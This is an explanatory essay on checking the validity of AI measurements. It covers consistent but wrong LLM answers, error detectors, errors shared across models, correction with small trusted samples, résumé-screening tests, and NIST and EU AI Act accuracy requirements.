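Inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often as consistent ones. Discarding the inconsistent answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of all the errors would remain, because nearly 90% of the answers were consistent. If consistency were unrelated to correctness, about 90% of the errors would have been among the consistent answers.

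A human reviewer who read the 2,378 inconsistent answers would find 801 errors, or one in every three answers. To find the other 1,213 errors, the reviewer would have to read 20,792 consistent answers, of which only one in 17 is wrong.

In 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. This share was 100% when the variants reordered the options and zero when they inserted irrelevant text. The zero probably reflects how the software compared answers more than how the models behaved, since those answers also had to agree closely to count as consistent.

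Zhang and colleagues also argue that their choice of threshold hardly matters, because the share of observations that were consistent but wrong fell only from 7.2% to 5.05% as they raised it from 0.5 to 1. Much of this stability comes from the scoring formula for multiple-choice questions:

consistency = 1 − H / log n

Here n is the number of answers and H is their entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when all the answers agree. Four matching answers score 1, and three against one score 0.59. No set of four answers scores between these values, so at any threshold from 0.6 to 1, only unanimous answers pass.

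The 60% is an average over quite different tasks. Consistent answers accounted for 48% of the errors on the easiest exam and 83% on the calculations from tables, so a developer would need a labelled sample from their own task to find the share there. The observations also overlap, because one repeated error can be counted many times. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used a stricter definition for *diffusion* language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. It classed 13.4% of wrong answers as highly stable both within a run and across 20 runs.

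How well agreement predicts correctness also depends on the model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 people who had each asked models the same question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% when at least 80% of its attempts agreed. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to write out its reasoning, the error rate was 42% overall and 28% when agreement was high.

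Some of this agreement depended on the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Repeating a question with the options in the same order hides this fault, as it does with position bias in judges.

### Detectors that look for disagreement

To detect errors with semantic entropy, a well-known method, researchers ask a model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this method separately on scattered and repeated errors. They counted an error as repeated, or "self-consistent", if the model's default answer and 15 randomly sampled answers were all wrong and all meant the same thing.

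Across four models and two sets of trivia and science questions, semantic entropy separated scattered errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For repeated errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, and six of the eight results were worse than guessing. This failure follows partly from the definition of entropy. An error that never varies has the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers vary a little, so the method rates the error as less likely to be wrong than those answers.

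Methods that do not rely on repetition therefore give more revealing results. The best was a small neural network that Tan and colleagues trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. On questions like those it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.96 for scattered errors and 0.75 to 0.86 for repeated ones. Adding the internal activity of a second model reading the same answer raised the figure for repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

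Across nine models from two families, larger models made far fewer scattered errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

Part of the cause may be post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five small models 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. They called an answer confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95%. Post-training multiplied the number of confident wrong answers by 10 to 35, depending on the model.

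When the researchers asked the trained models those questions ten more times, the models gave the same false answer every time for 68.4% of the confident errors. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 after it.

The multiples overstate the change, because the trained models were also confident about many more correct answers. Qwen3-8B had the largest increase, from 50 confident errors to 1,768. That is a 35-fold rise in the count, but errors as a share of all its confident answers rose tenfold, from 2.6% to 25.6%. For LLaMA-3.1-8B the share rose from 2.6% to 10.7%. The chat format explains only part of the effect. In a test that used the same plain prompts before and after post-training, the trained versions of three models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

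### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many models now have a reasoning mode, in which they write out a long chain of steps before they answer. This makes them more accurate, but it could also make their remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this by switching Qwen3's reasoning mode on and off. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would not have isolated the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in training and size as well. The test covered the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and five benchmarks. The model answered every question eight times.

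Althoubi measured how alike the errors were with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. If n of the eight answers are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

collision index = sum over all wrong answers a of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

In the example where the right answer is 12, five different wrong answers have an index of 0, and five answers of 15 have an index of 1. If three of the wrong answers were 15 and two were 9, the index would be (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 0.4. The results are averages over the questions with at least two wrong answers.

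| Benchmark | Type of answer | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | Open | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | Open | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four options | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparisons reuse the same two models and the same questions and so aren't independent.

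A more serious objection is that reasoning leaves fewer questions with errors, and these may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. On MATH-500, the smaller model had at least two wrong answers on 117 questions without reasoning and on only 25 with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions that had at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. One comparison had too few such questions, and the index rose in the other nine. The median rise was 0.124, compared with 0.133 in the original analysis.

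Voting should work less well when errors are more alike. But across the eight model settings that Althoubi tested, which included four other models, a vote of eight attempts removed about 25% of the errors that a single attempt made on MATH-500, both with and without reasoning. The vote added 1.1 percentage points to accuracy with reasoning and 3.5 without it, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to remove. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of errors with reasoning and 9% without.

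Voting remained useful because reasoning also made errors less common. A vote can give the wrong answer when fewer than half of the attempts are right, and switching reasoning on in Qwen3 cut the share of such questions from 36.9% to 13.6%. On these questions, voting still gave the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. More concentrated errors would produce a difference in this direction, but there were too few questions to confirm it.

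Althoubi also tried giving more weight to attempts in which the model appeared more confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat an unweighted vote by a statistically significant margin.

### Errors that several models share

As with panels of judges, a second model helps only if it makes different errors. For the eye charts, Wasif and colleagues used the most common answer across all models, modes and operators in place of the answer key. Over eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with this consensus had a correlation of 0.998 with true accuracy. That figure is a little high because each model's answers helped form the consensus, but the method worked mainly because the models had different faults, so the most common answer was right on most charts.

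In the finance study, the models' errors overlapped more. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 observations. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced about 45. This comparison may understate the overlap, because the 45 appears to be the expected number of shared errors of every kind, and the models had 282 of those. But two models can be wrong on the same questions without sharing a bias, because some questions are harder than others or have a wrong answer key.

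The evidence is stronger when models choose the same wrong option. In a small test with GPQA questions, Ding looked at cases where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 in 10 of 15 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10 of 14, about twice the rate expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of 12, too few to be sure of a difference from chance. A faulty answer key could explain some of these matches, and Ding notes that a few GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled.

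*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. The rate was higher for more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

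Tan and colleagues found much less overlap on questions with free-text answers. The larger Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer by chance when a question has only three wrong options, so agreement between models is probably better evidence on open questions than on multiple-choice ones.

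Choosing a second model from a different developer seems an obvious precaution, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, then

shared errors = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

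If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. The measured correlation between errors averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, which would raise that figure to 9.8% and 8.2%, respectively. Halving each model's error rate to 10% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2%, a much larger improvement than using models from different families.

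Their measurements on 15 models fit this. They used two methods to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. By the first method, the rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. By the second, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. A developer choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

### Consistent models and known medical mistakes

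Some products have a model check its own work, so developers may prefer one whose checks agree with its answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured this consistency in ten models. In one test, they asked a model for an example of a medical concept, then asked it whether the example was valid. They compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated errors from a collection confirmed by physicians.

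The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept, so the evidence rests on a comparison of ten models that differ in many other ways. The researchers also could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes, because a model that approves whatever it reads will seem very consistent and will also approve its own mistakes.

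### A modest warning from agents

Consistency is a better sign of correctness when a model works as an agent, using tools over several steps. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer each of 200 questions ten times by searching for documents and combining facts from them. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82 to 87% on questions where the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41 to 65% where they followed four or more. Differences in question difficulty explained part of this gap, and essentially all of it for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

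Variation between runs predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. This is modest, but better than asking the models how confident they were, which gave 0.48 to 0.55 for the three models Mehta tested that way.

Voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, because an early wrong step often led an agent to the same wrong answer each time. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better. For Claude, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, it raised accuracy from 74–82% to about 88%, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one point.

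Claude was the most consistent and the most accurate of the four models, the opposite of what the medical study might suggest. But 61% of its errors came on questions where its actions hardly varied, compared with 25% of Llama's, and variation was a weaker sign of error for Claude than for the other three. Some of these consistent errors were marking mistakes. Among the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong differed from the answer key only in form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

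## Checks that can find a constant error

A check can find a systematic error only if it brings in something that does not share the error. Laboratory measurements of arterial blood revealed the oximeters' bias because the laboratory instrument does not measure through skin. Swapping the order of two answers revealed position bias because the repeated trials had all used the same order.

Evaluators can compare a tool's output with trusted labels, cases with a known right answer, measurements made by a different method, or the results of using the tool. Any of these can share the tool's error.

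### Correcting an average with a small trusted sample

Suppose a school district has 10,100 essays and software that scores them from 1 to 6. The district picks 100 at random for a panel of experienced teachers to grade carefully. On those 100 essays, the software averages 3.75 and the panel 3.45, so the software scores 0.30 too high on average. The software averages 3.80 on the other 10,000. Subtracting the 0.30 error gives a corrected average of 3.50.

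Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. For an average, the formulas are

corrected average = machine average on unlabelled items − average error on labelled items

95% margin = 1.96 × √(variance of errors / n + variance of machine scores / N)

Here n is the number of labelled items, N is the number of unlabelled ones, and an error is the machine's score minus the trusted label. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.0 for the panel's grades, 0.9 for the software's scores and 0.5 for the errors.

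| Method | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, 10,000 essays | 3.80 | 3.78 to 3.82 |
| Panel alone, 100 essays | 3.45 | 3.25 to 3.65 |
| Software corrected by the panel | 3.50 | 3.40 to 3.60 |

The software alone gives the narrowest interval, but around the wrong value. Without the software, the panel would have to grade about 390 essays to match the precision of the corrected figure.

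Errors that vary from essay to essay widen the margin, but a constant bias does not, whatever its size. If the software scored 1.30 too high instead of 0.30, the district would subtract 1.30 and get the same margin.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on real data, including protein structures, galaxy images and satellite pictures of the Amazon. In every application, the interval from uncorrected predictions missed the true value. Researchers needed 21 labelled parcels of land with the method, and 35 without it, to show that the Amazon had lost any forest. For a question about health insurance, the method reduced the number of labels needed by a smaller proportion, from 6,653 to 5,569.

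Poor predictions can make the original method worse than using the labels alone. If the software's scores had nothing to do with the panel's, the margin in the example would be 0.26, compared with 0.20 for the panel alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ, which the method estimates from the data:

corrected average = panel average + λ × (machine average on unlabelled items − machine average on labelled items)

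With λ = 1, this is the original method, and the example again gives 3.45 + (3.80 − 3.75) = 3.50. With λ = 0, it doesn't use the software's output.

Subtracting 0.30 from every score corrects the average but may not correct each pupil's mark. If the software overrates long essays and underrates short ones, the subtraction lowers the marks for short essays, which were already too low. To correct the average for each group of pupils, the district needs labelled essays from that group.

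### Why high agreement did not prevent false findings

Many researchers use a trusted sample only to show that an LLM judge agrees with people, and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested this practice in simulations for the evalstats software package. The simulated groups were equally good, so any statistically significant difference between them was a false finding. A sound test at the usual 5% level produces a false finding 5% of the time.

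For ratings on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call almost perfect agreement. The rate returned to normal only above 0.99. For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement lowered the risk, but false findings still occurred about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81. These rates depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, so they do not show how many published findings are false.

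This is probably because random noise makes a bias harder to detect with a statistical test. Suppose a judge scores two equally good groups of 500 essays and adds 0.15 points to every essay in one group. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is 0.063, so the gap is 2.4 standard errors and statistically significant. A noisier judge whose scores had a standard deviation of 2 would agree less with people, but the same gap would be only 1.2 standard errors and not significant. The bias itself lowers quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, by only about 0.01, because it adds just 0.15², or 0.0225, to the average squared difference in the favoured group, where chance alone would give about 2.

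Arawjo found the same problem with 860 real essays by American students learning English. Trained raters gave nearly equal average scores to the four topics, from 3.06 to 3.15. Six language models from different providers also scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 120 essays, 30 per topic, the quadratic weighted kappa between the models' average and the raters' scores was 0.66. But on a standard test, the models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated essays on one topic, "Being busy". After Arawjo corrected the test using the raters' scores for the 120 sampled essays, the difference was not significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, the difference was significant in 5% of them.

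A bias can also hide a real improvement. In a constructed example, an instruction to write plainly raised the quality of feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge's scores were biased towards long texts and showed a loss of 0.08 points. The corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points. But with only 15 human labels for each version, the correction turned the loss into a gain in only about 63% of repeated samples.

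Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per group. Adding the models' scores to those labels can bring only a modest gain. For the English learners' essays, 30 human labels plus the models' scores were about as informative as 47 human labels alone. Arawjo advises discarding the judge's scores if their squared correlation with the human labels is below 0.2.

Developers also need separate labels for improving the judge, because its errors would be unusually small on any items used to improve it. A small sample can hide errors too. If a judge matches all 30 labels, the method makes no correction and treats the judge as flawless, although a judge that errs on nearly 10% of items could match 30 in a row by luck.

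### When the sample cannot be random

The correction assumes that the labelled items are like the rest. Suppose researchers use software to estimate what share of 10,000 social media posts are about inflation, and they label only the 1,000 posts that contain the word "inflation". The software's estimate is 10 percentage points too high for these posts and 2 points too low for the other 9,000, so it is 0.8 points too low overall. Researchers who saw only the error in the labelled posts would subtract 10 points from the overall estimate, leaving it 10.8 points too low.

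*The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, explains how to sample unevenly without this mistake. Every item must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and each label is weighted by the inverse of that chance. If the researchers label one in 10 of the posts that contain the word and one in 100 of the others, each label from the first group stands for 10 posts and each label from the second stands for 100.

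Sometimes trusted labels exist only for another place or time. Researchers may want to study a region that surveyors cannot reach, using a satellite model that was tested in a region they can. Dell and Rambachan describe two assumptions that could justify applying the test results to the new region. Suppose that farmers burned 20% of the fields in the surveyed region, and that the model flagged 90% of the burned fields and 10% of the others. In the new region, it flags half of all fields.

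- Under measurement stability, the model's error rates stay the same. If θ is the true share of burned fields, then 0.5 = 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ), so θ is 50%.
- Under outcome stability, a flag means the same thing in both regions. In the surveyed region, 69% of flagged fields and 2.7% of unflagged ones had burned. Applying these rates to the new region gives about 36%.

The same data give 50% or 36%, and no further calculation can show which is right. Measurement stability is more plausible here because burning produces the smoke that the satellite detects, but it could fail if the sensor changes. Outcome stability may suit a model that forecasts the outcome, such as a poverty score based on phone records.

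Researchers without trusted labels can estimate accuracy by comparing several imperfect measurements, provided that the errors are independent. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. Any two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A researcher who knows only this agreement rate can work backwards to 80% by assuming that the models are equally accurate and better than chance. If the models share errors and agree 90% of the time, the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 95%, even though each model is right only 80% of the time.

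Dell and Rambachan expect language models to share errors because they have similar designs, training data and feedback. They point to a method in which the researcher uses tests where the truth is known to set a limit on how far errors can overlap, then reports a range instead of a single figure. The researcher also states how much overlap would overturn the conclusion. This is more honest than assuming the errors are independent, but the range may be too wide to settle the question.

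### Applicants whose performance nobody sees

Employers learn how well people perform only if they hire them. This problem, called selective labels, can make a wrong prediction look well calibrated. Suppose 100 applicants have a long gap in their work history, and 40 of them would do the job well. Recruiters interview them all and hire the 20 who explain the gap best, of whom 16 do well. The records include the gap but not the explanation, so software trained on them predicts an 80% chance of success for anyone with a gap. If the same recruiters choose next year's staff in the same way, about 80% of the hires with a gap will again do well, which matches the prediction even though only 40% of all applicants with a gap would do well.

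Weighting cannot correct this error, because the rejected applicants had no chance of getting a label. The employer could hire a few of them at random, but this would cost money and some would do badly. A court could not reasonably release defendants at random to test a risk score.

Agreement with recruiters is also a poor standard, because recruiters make mistakes and have biases. Castleman, Shen and colleagues therefore built pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better by design (*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). They used language models to list the qualifications in 186 job advertisements and write a basic résumé for each that met every requirement. They then made a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications, or a stronger version by adding one to three preferred ones. Other pairs had the same qualifications in different words, with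 names or awards that suggested different races or genders.

Nine language models released in 2024 and 2025 compared the pairs, and they could pick a candidate or decline to choose. The table shows six of the models. The ranges are for résumés written by two different models, and the last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Picked the better candidate, one qualification apart | Picked the better candidate, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
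|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

Interpreting the results on unequal pairs requires the results on pairs of equally qualified candidates. Llama 3.3 70B seems worse than Llama 3.1 8B when candidates are one qualification apart, but 94% of the 70B model's failures were refusals to choose, whereas the 8B model picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its failures. A model that always declined to choose would score 100% on equal pairs and 0% on unequal ones.

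When the researchers made the models choose between equal candidates, many models favoured women and Black candidates and chose White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Comparing the models' choices with recruiters' choices could not have shown whether a difference came from bias in the models or in the recruiters.

Constructed cases have a right answer only because they are simple. A candidate who has all of a rival's qualifications plus one more is clearly better, but real employers often have to weigh a doctorate against five years of experience. The models also picked the better candidate 9 percentage points less often, on average, when the researchers started from real résumés posted on Reddit.

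The supposedly known answers can be wrong too. When Castleman and colleagues read 80 of the pairs, they found minor errors in four, such as a skill that changed only in the résumé's summary. They removed those four and filtered trivial edits out of the whole set, but some of the pairs they did not read may still be faulty. A difference of a percentage point or two between the best models therefore means little.

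### Two subjects and two methods

Another way to find a constant error is to measure the same thing with a method that has different faults. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed doing this for several traits at once and listing all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod table.

Take the history paper with long passages, where 20 units of variance came from history, 70 from reading speed and 10 from noise. Suppose the school has a science paper with the same make-up and also examines both subjects orally. In each oral exam, 60 units come from knowledge of the subject, 20 from confidence in speaking and 20 from noise. Knowledge of history and knowledge of science have a correlation of 0.3, and the other parts are unrelated. The table then looks like this, with reliabilities on the diagonal:

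| | Written history | Written science | Oral history | Oral science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written history | 0.90 | | | |
| Written science | 0.76 | 0.90 | | |
| Oral history | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.80 | |
| Oral science | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

Two measures of the same trait should correlate well even when the methods differ, which psychologists call convergent validity. The written and oral history exams correlate at only 0.35. Measures of different traits should correlate less, which they call discriminant validity. But the written history exam correlates at 0.76 with the written science exam, so a pupil's mark depends more on the type of exam than on the subject.

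If the written papers used short passages, the 70 units for reading speed would disappear. The correlation between written and oral history would rise to 0.63, and the correlation between written history and written science would fall to 0.20. The school could see the improvement without observing what the pupils know.

The comparison works only if the methods have different faults. If pupils who are still learning English lose marks in both the written and the oral exam, the shared loss raises the correlation and looks like evidence of validity. Two prompts for the same language model are an even weaker comparison. The table, like any set of correlations, also cannot reveal an error that is the same for everyone.

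This check also requires knowing how the traits should be related. Dell and Rambachan note that if the theory is weak, an unexpected correlation may come from an error in the theory rather than in the measure.

### Trying the tool in use

A trial can test whether people are better off when staff use the tool. For a sepsis alarm, a hospital could calculate every patient's score, show the alert for only a random half of those who reach the threshold, and compare deaths in the two groups. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, and counting deaths doesn't require anyone to agree on which patients had sepsis.

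The outcome used to check a tool must not depend on that tool. Deaths are a safe choice, but sepsis diagnoses are not, because the tool's alerts can influence them. A trial of a new oximeter should not use the time patients spend with low readings on that oximeter as its outcome.

Trials need many patients because useful effects are often small. The hospital would need about 4,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 15% to 13%. Doctors who see alerts for some patients may also become more watchful with the others, which would hide part of the benefit. Randomly assigning whole hospitals avoids most of this problem but takes even more patients. The vendor may also replace the model before the results are available.

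Even a clear result does not show whether the scores were right. Mortality may stay the same because the alarm is wrong or because busy nurses ignore it. Mortality may fall because any alarm, even a random one, makes staff look at patients more often. The hospital still needs to check the scores against a reference standard to separate these explanations. It also needs to compare results by group, since an average benefit can hide harm to some patients.

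### When the reference standard is wrong

A biased reference standard can make a good test look worse than a bad one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the standard test finds 80 of them with no false alarms. A perfect new test would find all 100, but the 20 extra cases would be counted as false alarms. Another new test that missed the same 20 patients as the standard would appear to make no errors.

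Doctors would have to use a better method to recheck the cases where a test and the standard disagree, plus a random sample of the cases where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would show that the perfect test was right, because doctors would find that the 20 patients really were ill. But the other test never disagrees with the standard, so doctors would recheck none of its results and would not find the 20 patients it missed.

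Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness. If the panel of teachers in the essay example graded 0.2 points too generously, the corrected average would also be 0.2 points too high, and its confidence interval would not show the error. Dell and Rambachan state that no method can correct arbitrary errors in a machine's scores using labels that also have arbitrary errors. They advise researchers to concentrate on producing a small sample of the best labels they can. For a yes-or-no question and a reasonably accurate model, a couple of hundred labels are often enough.

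Sometimes there is no agreed correct label. For example, economists measure uncertainty about economic policy by counting newspaper articles that express it, but they can reasonably disagree about which articles do. Dell and Rambachan recommend writing down explicit criteria, including how to treat borderline cases, and testing the software against those criteria. When careful labellers still disagree, the criteria may be unclear, and averaging the labels would hide that.

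This shows whether the software follows the criteria, but not whether the criteria capture the right concept. Researchers have to argue for the concept separately, or report results under several definitions, as Dutta and colleagues did for sepsis. Dell and Rambachan reject defining the concept as whatever a particular model outputs, because two researchers with different prompts would then be studying different things.

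### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is "valid and reliable" before they deploy it, and to document how far its results generalise (the *Measure* function). It also asks them to document "construct validation" (the *Map* function).

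The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* defines validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use, which is close to the definition in the *Standards* for educational tests. It uses reliability in the engineering sense of running without failure. It defines accuracy as closeness to the true values or "the values accepted as being true", so a proxy could count as true if everyone accepts it. The chapter calls for realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, but makes it optional to report accuracy separately for different groups.

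NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics relates to the definition of validity, but the revision could affect the guidance on bias between groups.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act will apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and for grading students. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs influence its later inputs.

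These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the Council of the EU. The law firm Garrigues reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

Article 15 requires both consistency and accuracy, so a system that is merely repeatable would not comply. But it does not mention validity or specify what a system has to be accurate about. A company could report how often its hiring software agrees with recruiters without showing whether the recruiters choose well. Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, states that the level of accuracy should suit the system's intended purpose, which gives regulators some grounds to object to a poor proxy. Article 10, on data, more directly requires developers of high-risk systems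 to examine their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure.
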